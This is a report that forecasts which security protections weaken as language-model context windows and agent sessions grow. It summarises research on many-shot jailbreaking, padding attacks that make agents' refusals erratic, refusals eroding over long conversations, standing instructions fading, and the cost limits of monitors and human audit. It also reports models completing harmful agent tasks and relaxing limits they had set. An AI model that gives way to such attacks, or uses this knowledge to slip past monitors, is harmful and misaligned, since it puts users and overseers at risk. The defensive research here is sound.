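# Forecasting Which Security Protections Fail as AI Context Windows Grow

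## Context windows and the protections that depend on their size

A context window is the most text a language model can take into account at once. In 2020, the window of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, held about three pages. The leading models of late 2026 accept around 1,500 pages in a single request. Agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, process far more than that in one job.

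Developers keep these systems safe partly through protections that depend on what the model reads. They train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore commands planted in web pages, put rules at the start of a session, run automated checks on the text going in and out, and have people review the record afterwards. A protection that works on three pages may not work on 1,500. The practical question is which of these protections will fail as context windows grow, and whether the history of that growth helps predict the failures.

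### Tokens, windows and attention

Models measure text in tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word such as "cat", or a piece of a longer word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so a token is roughly three quarters of a word. The context window has to hold both the model's input and its answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. When a conversation outgrows the window, the simplest approach, which AI Toolbox describes, is to drop the oldest tokens and continue without them.

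A model uses attention to draw on everything in its window. For each new token it produces, the model scores the relevance of every token already there and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. If one relevant token's score exceeds the scores of *n* irrelevant tokens by a margin *s*, its weight is e^s / (e^s + n). The token gets half of the total weight when *s* equals the natural logarithm of *n*, which is about 7.6 in a window of 2,048 tokens and 13.8 in a window of a million. In the larger window, a margin of 7.6 would give the token only about 0.2% of the weight. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and in layers, and training sharpens the scores, so the formula explains why longer windows make it harder to give a relevant token enough weight, but it does not predict any given model's accuracy.

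### The growth record

GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens. By June 2023, the longest version of GPT-4 took about 32,000. Anthropic's Claude 2 took 100,000 that July, and Claude 2.1 took 200,000 in November. In February 2024, Google previewed Gemini 1.5 with a window of 1 million tokens. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, had accepted 30,720 tokens of input, according to the programmer Simon Willison, so the limit grew 34-fold in one model generation. By May, Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 million. Meta advertised a window of 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

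The research group Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. From a set of 123 models, it selected those whose windows were among the ten longest on the day of their release, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length over time. The data end in June 2025, which is an important limitation.

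### Advertised and effective length

An advertised window is the limit on how much input the software will accept. Effective length is the input length up to which a model still performs a given task to a stated standard, and it can be a tiny fraction of the window.

Epoch AI estimated it with two benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model has understood a long story. MRCR hides near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to retrieve one particular instance; Epoch AI used the easier setting, with a single distractor. For each model it fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of input length, read off the length at which accuracy would be 80%, and averaged the two benchmarks. These are some of the results, with the share of the window worked out from them:

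| Model | Release | Advertised window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| Grok-3 | April 2025 | 130,000 | 14,693 | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

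Window size is a poor guide to effective length. Scout had the longest window but fell below the standard at less than a page of text. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, had a fifth of GPT-4.1's window but about 52 times its effective length.

Epoch AI reports that the input length at which top models reach 80% accuracy rose more than 250-fold in nine months. The data clearly show an increase, but its size is uncertain. In the same data, the increase from the best model of September 2024 to the best of June 2025 is about 128-fold, and the 90% interval on the annual rate runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so the 877,000-token figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is partly extrapolated. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both dated March 2025, differ by a factor of nine (122,505 and 13,643 tokens). Effective length also depends on the task as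 well as the model. With seven distractors instead of one, the June 2025 Gemini stayed above 80% accuracy only at 8,000 tokens.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found a similar result under tighter control. Long-context tests often get harder as they get longer, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, kept the task the same and varied only the amount of irrelevant text around it. Its researchers planted one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers, asked a question that the sentence answers, and repeated this at eight input lengths and eleven sentence positions. Across 18 models, accuracy fell as the input grew. It fell faster when the question and the sentence had little wording in common, and faster still when the surrounding text contained sentences that nearly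 answered the question. The sentence's position made no notable difference. The finding about wording is the most worrying for security, because someone hiding a harmful passage has no reason to phrase it the way a checker would.

Small deployment choices also change effective context length. Willison noted that in December 2023, Anthropic added one line to the end of a prompt and raised Claude 2.1's score from 27% to 98% on a test of recalling a single buried sentence. A default setting had the opposite effect in January 2025, when Willison gave 63,014 tokens of code to a model built for a million and it described what seemed to be only the last file. Ollama, the program running the model, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens, so the model received only about 3% of the input. An automated safety check set up the same way would miss the other 97%, and its operator might never notice.

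The advertised window limits how much text an attacker can put in front of a model, while the effective length limits how much of that text the model can handle competently. Text beyond the effective length but within the window reaches the model and gets poor scrutiny. A longer effective length narrows the gap between the two, which helps the defender, but it also makes the model better at picking up whatever an attacker wants it to.

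### Where the growth is in late 2026

Advertised windows at the leading laboratories have stopped growing. GPT-4.1 accepted 1,047,576 tokens in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same limits for its successor, released on 17 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* gives the same figure for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Google's window has shrunk from a peak of 2 million to 1 million for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. Google had advertised 2 million as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stayed at 1 million, and FutureSearch factored this precedent into its June 2026 forecast, *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5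 Pro officially advertise*.

If context windows had grown 30-fold a year from 1 million tokens in April 2025, they would reach about 290 million in December 2026. Even 10-fold growth a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, would give 46 million. Anyone who had used the trend to predict when a protection would fail would have been badly wrong. The plateau may not be a technical limit, though. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens and, according to Epoch AI, did not release it because of the cost of running it. Growth could resume quickly if costs fall far enough.

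What has spread is access to the million. In Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* even the small Haiku 5.5 has a window of 1 million tokens, while several models from earlier in the year have 500,000. (The figure can depend on the product. Opus 4.6 has 500,000 in that list of chat plans, but developers who call it directly have had the full million since March 2026.)

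Prices for long inputs have also changed, though unevenly. In August 2025, Anthropic charged double for input when a request to Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded 200,000 tokens. By March 2026, Willison reported, it had dropped the surcharge for its newer models. OpenAI still doubles the input price above 272,000 tokens, so filling GPT-6 Astra's input limit once costs about $18. Google raised its base price from $2 to $4 per million input tokens on 1 December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*.

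The price of rereading probably matters more than any of these. An agent typically sends its whole session history back to the model at every step, and caching lets the provider charge less for the unchanged part. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists new input at $8 per million tokens and cached input at $0.20, a fortieth as much. If an agent works for 200 steps and adds 4,000 tokens at each, its history ends at 800,000 tokens, but the model processes about 80 million in total. Caching cuts the price of that input from about $640 to about $22, leaving aside any fee for writing to the cache, so long sessions become an ordinary expense.

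Session intake, meaning all the tokens an agent reads during a task, has no fixed limit. It can exceed the context window because software can replace earlier parts of the session with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of the task. If a thousand subagents each filled a million-token window once, they would read a billion tokens in total. Work on a computer screen also uses tokens quickly. Epoch AI estimates that at two screenshots a second and 250 tokens per screenshot, a million tokens last about half an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would use about 14 million.

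Growth in late 2026 is therefore mainly in how much text a session takes in, supported by cheap rereading. Effective context length was rising steeply when Epoch AI's series ended in June 2025. Most models then used only a small part of their advertised windows, so effective length could still rise considerably even with window sizes flat. The series doesn't show how far it has risen since then.

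### Attacks, monitors and error rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training should make it refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in a web page, email or file, and the model treats that text as an instruction while working for an innocent user. The attack success rate for both is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

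A monitor is any automated check that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags harm. Some monitors are guardrails, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the numerical activations inside the monitored model as it runs. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, and its recall is one minus the miss rate. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

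Interpreting the miss rate and the false alarm rate requires knowing how common harm is. If 10 of 1,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor flags 8 of them along with 20 of the 990 harmless ones, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is about 2%. But 20 of its 28 flags are wrong, and someone has to review each one.

Each of these rates holds only for the input lengths tested. A protection's break point is the input length at which it drops below a stated minimum standard. Forecasting which protection will fail next means estimating these break points and comparing them with the amounts of text that models will actually read.

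### Four ways length acts on a protection

Models pick up patterns from examples in their input without further training. A longer window holds more examples, and an attacker can supply them. Many-shot jailbreaking, for instance, fills a prompt with faked exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. At 200 tokens per exchange, GPT-3's window had room for ten, compared with 5,000 in a million-token window.

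An agent that reads more text is exposed to more people who could have planted an instruction in it. If a web page is 2,000 tokens long, a million tokens is 500 pages, each of which could contain an attack. One successful attack may be enough for the attacker. The whole task's exposure increases with the number of pages, even if the average page becomes no more dangerous.

Dilution means that the passage that matters takes up a smaller share of the input as the input grows. A 100-token rule makes up about 5% of a 2,048-token window and 0.01% of a million-token one. The same is true of a harmful passage that a monitor is supposed to find. In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, complained that models stopped obeying their standing instructions once he gave them more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens (quoted by Willison). This is one practitioner's experience with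 models now long out of date, but it is the kind of failure we would expect dilution to cause.

A guardrail that processes everything the model processes adds a cost that grows with the cost of running the model. Human reviewers are limited by time. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An operator who lacks the money or time for a full check will check a sample or a summary, and the protection then covers less than it appears to.

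Each protection faces its own mix of these pressures, and they do not all respond to the same measure of length.

| Protection | What it is meant to do | Main pressure from length | Length that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Make the model decline harmful requests | More examples to learn from | Input to a single request |
| Standing instructions | Keep the operator's rules in force all session | Dilution; loss in compaction | Tokens since the rule appeared |
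| Resistance to injected commands | Keep the model from obeying untrusted text | More untrusted items | Untrusted part of session intake |
| Monitors | Flag harmful inputs, outputs or internal states | Dilution; cost of checking | Monitor's own effective length; session intake |
| Human audit | Catch what automated checks miss | Cost of checking | Session intake |

OpenAI reached a context window of about a million tokens in April 2025, Anthropic opened one to developers that August, and neither has gone meaningfully further since. An attacker targeting the longest-window models therefore has about as much room in a single request as in late 2025. The new pressure on those models' refusal training comes mainly from the models getting better at learning from examples that already fit in the window. Pressure has kept growing on the protections that depend on session intake, so forecasts for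 them have to start from how much agents read over a whole task rather than from window size.

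## Refusal training and the record of past window increases

Refusal training has the best-documented failure of any protection that depends on what a model reads, and one group of researchers predicted it a year ahead. Developers do this training before release by showing the model good answers to imitate (supervised learning) and rewarding the answers people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). After release, the model's weights usually stay fixed, so an attacker can influence it only through the text in its context window.

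### The 2023 forecast

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery et al., 2023) argued that this kind of training cannot hold against prompts of unlimited length. The paper appeared in April 2023, three months before Claude 2 was released with a window of 100,000 tokens. Within a simplified mathematical framework, it proved that if a model still has any probability of behaving in some way, there is a prompt that brings out that behaviour, and that longer prompts do so more reliably.

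The framework gives every sentence a score for a behaviour such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It then treats the model's output, P, as a mixture of two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text and P₊ produces well-behaved text. α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. Training can make α tiny, but the theorem assumes it stays above zero.

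A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the bad component after a prompt are the starting odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how probable the prompt is under P₋, divided by how probable it is under P₊. Suppose each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds by at least e^β. After n sentences the odds have grown by a factor of at least e^(βn), which sooner or later overwhelms any fixed α. The theorem gives a number of sentences that is enough:

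n = (1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Some prompt of this length pushes the model's average score below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative upper bound on the bad component's average score under any prompt, and ε is a margin the attacker can make as small as they like.

In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If we take 24 and 10, α is about one in 26 billion. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives a length of fewer than three sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

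How much of this applies to a real model depends on the assumptions. The mixture is a weak assumption, since one can split any distribution of text into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part. The strong assumption is that β does not shrink as the prompt grows, meaning that the two components stay as easy to tell apart after a thousand sentences as after one. If they grow more alike, each new sentence supplies less evidence and the attack needs a longer prompt, a case the paper covers in an appendix. The proof also assumes that the bad component stays bad under every prompt and that nothing outside the model filters the input. Finally, it builds its prompt from text produced by P₋, a component nobody can extract from a real model.

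To test the theorem, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for P₋. They fed its sentences to the original model, which became disagreeable after about three, close to the formula's prediction. A default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Being disagreeable is very different from helping someone build a weapon, so this result is weak evidence about dangerous requests. In a model without RLHF, β was about a fifth as large. This suggests that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to elicit with the right text, though Wolf and colleagues left this as a conjecture.

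They also calculated how much other defences would lengthen an attack, and found that none protects against attacks of every length. A safety prompt at the start of the input adds an amount proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as well-behaved text, so an attacker who goes turn by turn has to write more. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of answers, divided by β, which is very little.

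Wolf and colleagues noted that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. The theorem was right about the direction, but three sentences fit easily in GPT-3's window, so no one could have used it to predict which increase would break refusal training in practice.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In April 2024, Anthropic published a public announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), and a paper with the details, Anil, Durmus and colleagues' *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. The researchers varied the number of faked examples of compliance before the attacker's real request and measured the effect on the model's final answer.

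The researchers used three kinds of test: requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, and innocent questions to which a compromised model would reply with an insult. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256. On the harmful requests, the researchers used prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, about 34 times GPT-3's whole window, and the success rate was still rising at that length. On the personality questions, the attack worked with about 128 examples on all five models compared, which included Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The comparison left out Google's models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the longest window at the time, because they did not provide the probabilities it required.

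Those probabilities matter because they reveal a trend long before an attack succeeds often enough to count. The researchers recorded how probable the model thought a harmful answer was, took the negative logarithm, and averaged over many requests. The result followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

A lower value on the left side means a harmful answer is more likely. C sets how unlikely that answer is when there are few examples. The exponent α (unrelated to the α in the theorem) sets how fast the value falls as examples are added. K is a floor that the curve approaches but never goes below. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C setting the intercept and α the slope.

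Some made-up values show why the distinction matters. Let C be 8, α be 0.4 and K be zero, with each example taking 200 tokens. The table gives the typical probability of a harmful answer (the geometric mean over requests) for this model and for two strengthened versions of it.

| Examples | Length (tokens) | Original model | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
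| 256 | 51,200 | 42% | 18% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 77% | 59% | 23% |

Doubling C looks far better than halving α in a test with five examples but is far worse at a million tokens, so a developer who checked only short prompts would choose the wrong fix. If C doubles, the attacker needs 5.7 times as many examples for the same result. One generation of window growth could make room for them, since Gemini's input limit grew 34-fold between versions 1.0 and 1.5. Halving α squares the number of examples needed, so an attack that took 256 would need about 65,500, or 13 million tokens.

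### Why more training only delayed it

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised learning and RLHF changed the intercept but not the exponent. Both made harmful answers less likely at the start, but additional examples still weakened the models' resistance at the same rate. The researchers then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten faked examples and rewarding or demonstrating harmless answers, and got the same result. Anthropic wrote that this sort of fix "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

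The likely reason is that the attack exploits in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the input, which developers want models to have. Anil and colleagues measured this ability on six ordinary tests, including trivia and common-sense reasoning, and found power laws of the same form. They also showed that simplified versions of a known attention mechanism, the induction head, produce similar curves. Training a model to refuse changes its default behavior but doesn't stop it from learning from what it reads, and a change that did would probably make the model worse at legitimate work.

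One of their controls supports this explanation. The trained models kept learning from examples of harmful answers, but when the prompt showed harmless answers instead, the slope fell to nearly zero. The models already gave harmless answers by default, so they had nothing left to learn.

Still, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. The supervised experiment was tested on prompts with at most 30 examples, and the targeted reinforcement learning used a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Training on prompts with hundreds of examples might have worked better. Anil and colleagues showed that the standard methods of the time neither lowered the exponent nor raised the floor K, but they leave open that a different kind of training that did either could succeed.

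"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also expresses doubt that delay alone would be enough in the long run. Combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again, which shortens the prompt the attack needs. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also had larger exponents. In the made-up example, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the number of examples needed from 256 to about 84. Refusal training can therefore become less effective even if context windows stay the same size.

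With a constant β, the model in the 2023 theorem resists for a while and then gives way within a few sentences. The measured curves had no such tipping point, and each extra example had less effect than the one before, which is roughly what we would expect if β shrinks as the prompt gets longer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it concerns the best possible prompt and a faked dialogue need not be the best. Forecasting, however, requires the rate, which came from measurement.

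### The defence that worked

Two other defences changed the prompt, not the model. The researchers tested them on requests involving deception, using an attack with 205 faked examples that succeeded 61% of the time without either defence. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%. Putting a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The results were similar for shorter attacks.

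Anil and colleagues do not establish why the warning worked so much better. A plausible explanation is that the attack depends on the number of examples, so a few refusals have little effect against 205 examples of compliance. A warning is an instruction, and a model may follow it however many examples surround it. Its second half also sits next to the request, where the length of the dialogue matters least.

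The 2% figure covers a single category of request and prompts with 205 examples, which at 200 tokens each would fill only about 4% of a million-token window. The paper does not measure how much the warning reduces the model's usefulness, leaving that to later work. A model that reads a warning about manipulation with every prompt might well become suspicious of innocent users who supply many examples.

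Anthropic said that limiting the length of the context window would solve the problem completely, but it preferred to look for a solution that would let users keep the benefits of long inputs.

### Long inputs with nothing harmful in them

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported from tests of up to 128,000 tokens that the length of the input matters more than what the examples contain. In-context learning therefore cannot be the whole explanation for many-shot jailbreaking, and ordinary long inputs, which nobody wrote as an attack, need testing too.

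Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues tested agents this way in *When Refusals Fail* (December 2025). They started from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks an agent to carry out harmful jobs, such as fraud or disinformation, using simulated software tools. It also has harmless jobs for comparison. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after each job's description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks. For each run, they recorded whether the agent refused and how much of the job it completed.

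When random padding was added after the job description, refusal rates rose for one model and fell for another. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model with a window of a million tokens, refused about 5% of harmful jobs without padding and about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast, an xAI model with a window of 2 million tokens, started at about 80% and fell to about 10%, according to the paper's abstract. The results section describes the final rate as half the original, which would be nearer 40%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.

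Refusal rates alone give a misleading picture of these results. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but it did not complete more harmful tasks because it could no longer complete even harmless ones, on which it scored zero. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals don't show that it became safer either. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens it refused less than at 200,000, while its abilities kept declining.

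DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with a 128,000-token window, had the most worrying result, though a small one. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks. It was still competent at those lengths, so weaker refusals could lead to harm. Grok 4 Fast avoided this only because it stopped working. As effective context lengths grow, agents will stay competent over longer inputs, and this accidental protection will disappear. The most important question is whether refusals will recover along with competence, which we can't determine from four models from 2025. GPT-5 is at least evidence that a capable model can keep refusing.

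Performance also fell faster when the padding came after the job than when it came before. Padding after the job is more like an agent that receives its instructions and then reads for hours, while padding before the job is like a user making a new request late in a long session.

The experiment was small, with at most 44 distinct harmful tasks from the easiest version of the benchmark, so each task accounts for more than two percentage points. The researchers reached most of the models through an intermediary, whose filters may have affected the refusals. They stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks beyond 10,000 tokens, partly because of the cost.

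### Long conversations

A conversation can weaken refusals well before it fills the context window. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) sampled conversations to a depth of 101, with 50 repetitions for each combination of model and prompt. Nearly all of the assistants' responses were safe in the opening turns. The safe share began to fall at a depth of three or four and was roughly 45% by a depth of eleven.

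The harmfulness of the user's latest message can't explain the whole decline in the assistants' safety. After a depth of 30 to 40, about half or more of the user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the assistants' safety stayed lower and declined further near the end. Something earlier in the conversation must also contribute, although the experiment does not show that accumulated text is the only cause. Even if accumulated text is an important cause, the number of tokens is unlikely to be the main problem at a depth of eleven. A concession the model has already made seems a better candidate, since it becomes an example for the model to follow.

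Models also have trouble when no single message states the harmful purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) kept the harmful objective and the input length fixed, and varied how much the model had to infer. Models refused more reliably when the harmful request was explicit than when they had to infer the aim. Because the length was fixed, this result shows that a model can pass a padding test and still miss a harmful purpose scattered across a long document.

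### What developers test at release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has the most detailed recent results. The two names refer to one model with different outer safeguards. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of single harmful requests sent by developers without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its consumer site, the figure was 99.53%.

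To test longer exchanges, Anthropic had another Claude model play users who steer a conversation towards harm. The new model did about as well as its predecessor overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They did not find these patterns pervasive, but the card lists holding a judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement. This report from the developer of a current model fits the evidence from the conversation experiments.

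The card has no separate heading for refusal rates by input length, and its long-context section is among the capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, is arranged the same way. It lists two tests of how well the model uses long inputs under capabilities, while the safeguards chapter lists single requests, ambiguous requests and conversations of several turns. The Opus 4.6 card reports whether the model can retrieve a detail from a very long input, but none of its headings indicates a test of whether the model still refuses after reading one.

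xAI's results are thinner and have a different weakness. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, the model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat, and with only 1% to 2% when the user attempted a jailbreak. On AgentHarm the violation rate was 30%. The gap suggests that refusals in chat are a poor guide to refusals in agents, which are the systems that read the most. xAI gives no breakdown by length for either.

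These tests neglect a principle OpenAI has stated, that evaluations should match the length of tasks in real use. OpenAI wrote this after incidents with a model that works for long periods, which led it to pause the model's internal deployment. Public benchmarks are much shorter than real tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues note that LongSafety, a benchmark designed for safety on long inputs, uses about 5,000 tokens, or 0.5% of a million-token window.

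### The dated record

We can compare the release dates of four models with the dates when someone published a report that their refusals failed over long inputs or long conversations.

| Model and window (tokens) | Released | Failure published | Gap | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (100,000) | July 2023 | April 2024: many-shot jailbreaking | 9 months | Changes to the prompt; some mitigations in place before publication |
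| GPT-4.1-nano (1 million) | April 2025 | December 2025: refusals rise and competence falls with padding | 8 months | None known |
| Grok 4 Fast (2 million) | September 2025 | December 2025: refusals and competence both fall with padding | 3 months | None known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (1 million, no increase) | September 2026 | September 2026: limits sometimes relax over a conversation | None | System prompt, partial |

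Grok 4 Fast is the clearest example of how a release test can miss the problem. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests when its added safeguards were in place. The summary of those results gives no input lengths. Within three months, Hadeliya and colleagues found the collapse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at no more than 5% of the advertised window. The two results are compatible because xAI tested the model on a set of harmful queries, while the later study tested agents carrying out tasks.

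The shrinking gaps do not establish a trend, because two of the four rows come from the same small study and the last is a developer's report on its own model. Publication also lags behind discovery. Anthropic had confidentially told other developers about many-shot jailbreaking before it announced the attack, and had already put some defences in place. The nine months are therefore an upper limit on how long the weakness went unnoticed, and do not measure how long Anthropic took to fix it once it knew.

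The record is also skewed towards models that are cheap to test. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast are both low-cost models, and Hadeliya and colleagues say that their budget limited which models they could include. Filling GPT-6 Astra's input limit once costs about $18, so a single full-length request for each of 44 tasks would cost about $800, and an agent makes many requests per task. OpenAI could easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for a small research group. If the most expensive models have few published failures at full length, the reason may only be that few outsiders have tested them at that length.

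The record does support a change in the kind of failure. In 2024, getting past a model's refusals took a deliberate attack with dozens or hundreds of faked examples. By late 2025, meaningless padding was enough to make refusals erratic in some models. In the September 2026 results, failures appear over the course of a conversation and don't require a window anywhere near a million tokens. A forecast based only on the advertised window would have missed the last two kinds of failure, because window size is a poor guide to where a model's refusals start to become unreliable.

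The fixes also all work by adding text to the context window. The warning added to the prompt cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2%, and Anthropic's consumer system prompt cut harmful responses to single requests about elevenfold. xAI found that Grok 4 Fast refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt included the refusal policy. Developers have been compensating for weaknesses in refusal training with written instructions, which compete for the model's attention with everything else it reads. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, a safety prompt of fixed length delays failure by only a fixed amount.

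## Standing instructions in long sessions

A standing instruction is a rule that someone states once and expects a model to follow for the rest of a session. Operators usually put these rules in the system prompt, but a user might also type one, such as "ask me before deleting anything." Many of these rules are specific to one company or task, so refusal training provides no backup when the model stops following them.

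Long sessions weaken a standing instruction in two ways. The model can follow it less reliably even though it is still in the context window, or compaction can remove it by leaving it out of the summary.

### The share argument

A 2,000-token system prompt makes up 25% of an 8,000-token context but only 0.2% of a million-token one. Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, points out that a fixed-length prompt's share tends to zero as the context grows, and concludes that the prompt's influence on the output declines with it.

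That would follow if models spread their attention evenly, but attention is learned, and a model can score some tokens far above others. If it scores every token of the prompt above all the other tokens by a margin *m*, the prompt's share of the attention weight is

s·e^m / (s·e^m + l − s)

When *m* is zero, the prompt's share of attention is s/l. When *m* is about 5.1, the 2,000-token prompt gets 25% of the weight even in a million-token context, and training could plausibly produce a margin that large. Attention weight is also different from influence, since a ten-word rule can change an answer completely while pages of log files change nothing. So the share shows the direction of the pressure, but we can't use it to predict the length at which a rule will fail.

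Compliance with a rule may level off rather than decline steadily. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift over a conversation as a random process that stays within bounds. If that model is right, a forecaster would need to estimate the level at which compliance settles.

### Measurements of fading

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards in ChatGPT "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI was describing trained behaviour more than written rules, and it gave no numbers. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and harder conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI was still working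 on the problem in May 2026, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge over time.

Researchers have measured fading mostly with simple formatting rules, which a program can check. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave four open models rules such as "start each response with the word 'Indeed'" and padded the conversations to as many as 50 turns. The assistant's earlier answers mattered more than where the rule appeared. If they followed the rule, the next answer usually did too. The smaller models even followed unstated rules by copying the pattern in earlier answers. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same in-context learning.

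A single violation could therefore greatly reduce later compliance. In one test, every answer followed the rule until the researchers inserted one that broke it, five turns before the final question. Google's Gemma2 27B then followed the rule 74% of the time in 10-turn conversations, but only 32% in 50-turn ones. The longest of these conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens, so a full context window did not cause the decline.

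Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models follow prohibitions less often as a session gets longer but keep following requirements. In the experiment, models worked through a scripted debugging job and read eight formatting rules from a file near the start. By turn 25, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 20% of trials, down from 73% at turn 5, but it included a required incident number every time. Both rules came from the same file, so the share argument would predict similar declines.

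The general claim about prohibitions is much weaker than this example suggests. Mistral Large 3 almost always obeyed two of the other four prohibitions at turn 25, and Gemma 4 31B rarely broke a rule at any depth. Qwen 3.5 failed one of the requirements more than half the time. Robinette and colleagues' slip test shows the opposite pattern. Between 10 and 50 turns, Gemma2 27B's compliance with style rules, which are mostly requirements, fell from 84% to 2%, while its compliance with security and alignment rules, which are mostly prohibitions, fell only from 65% to 58%.

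Both results could arise because the model copies its own earlier answers. Each compliant answer contains the required phrase, so the model has examples to copy until it omits the phrase and breaks the pattern. When the model obeys a ban, its answer contains nothing visible to copy. Gamage considers this explanation but favours attention dilution, and acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

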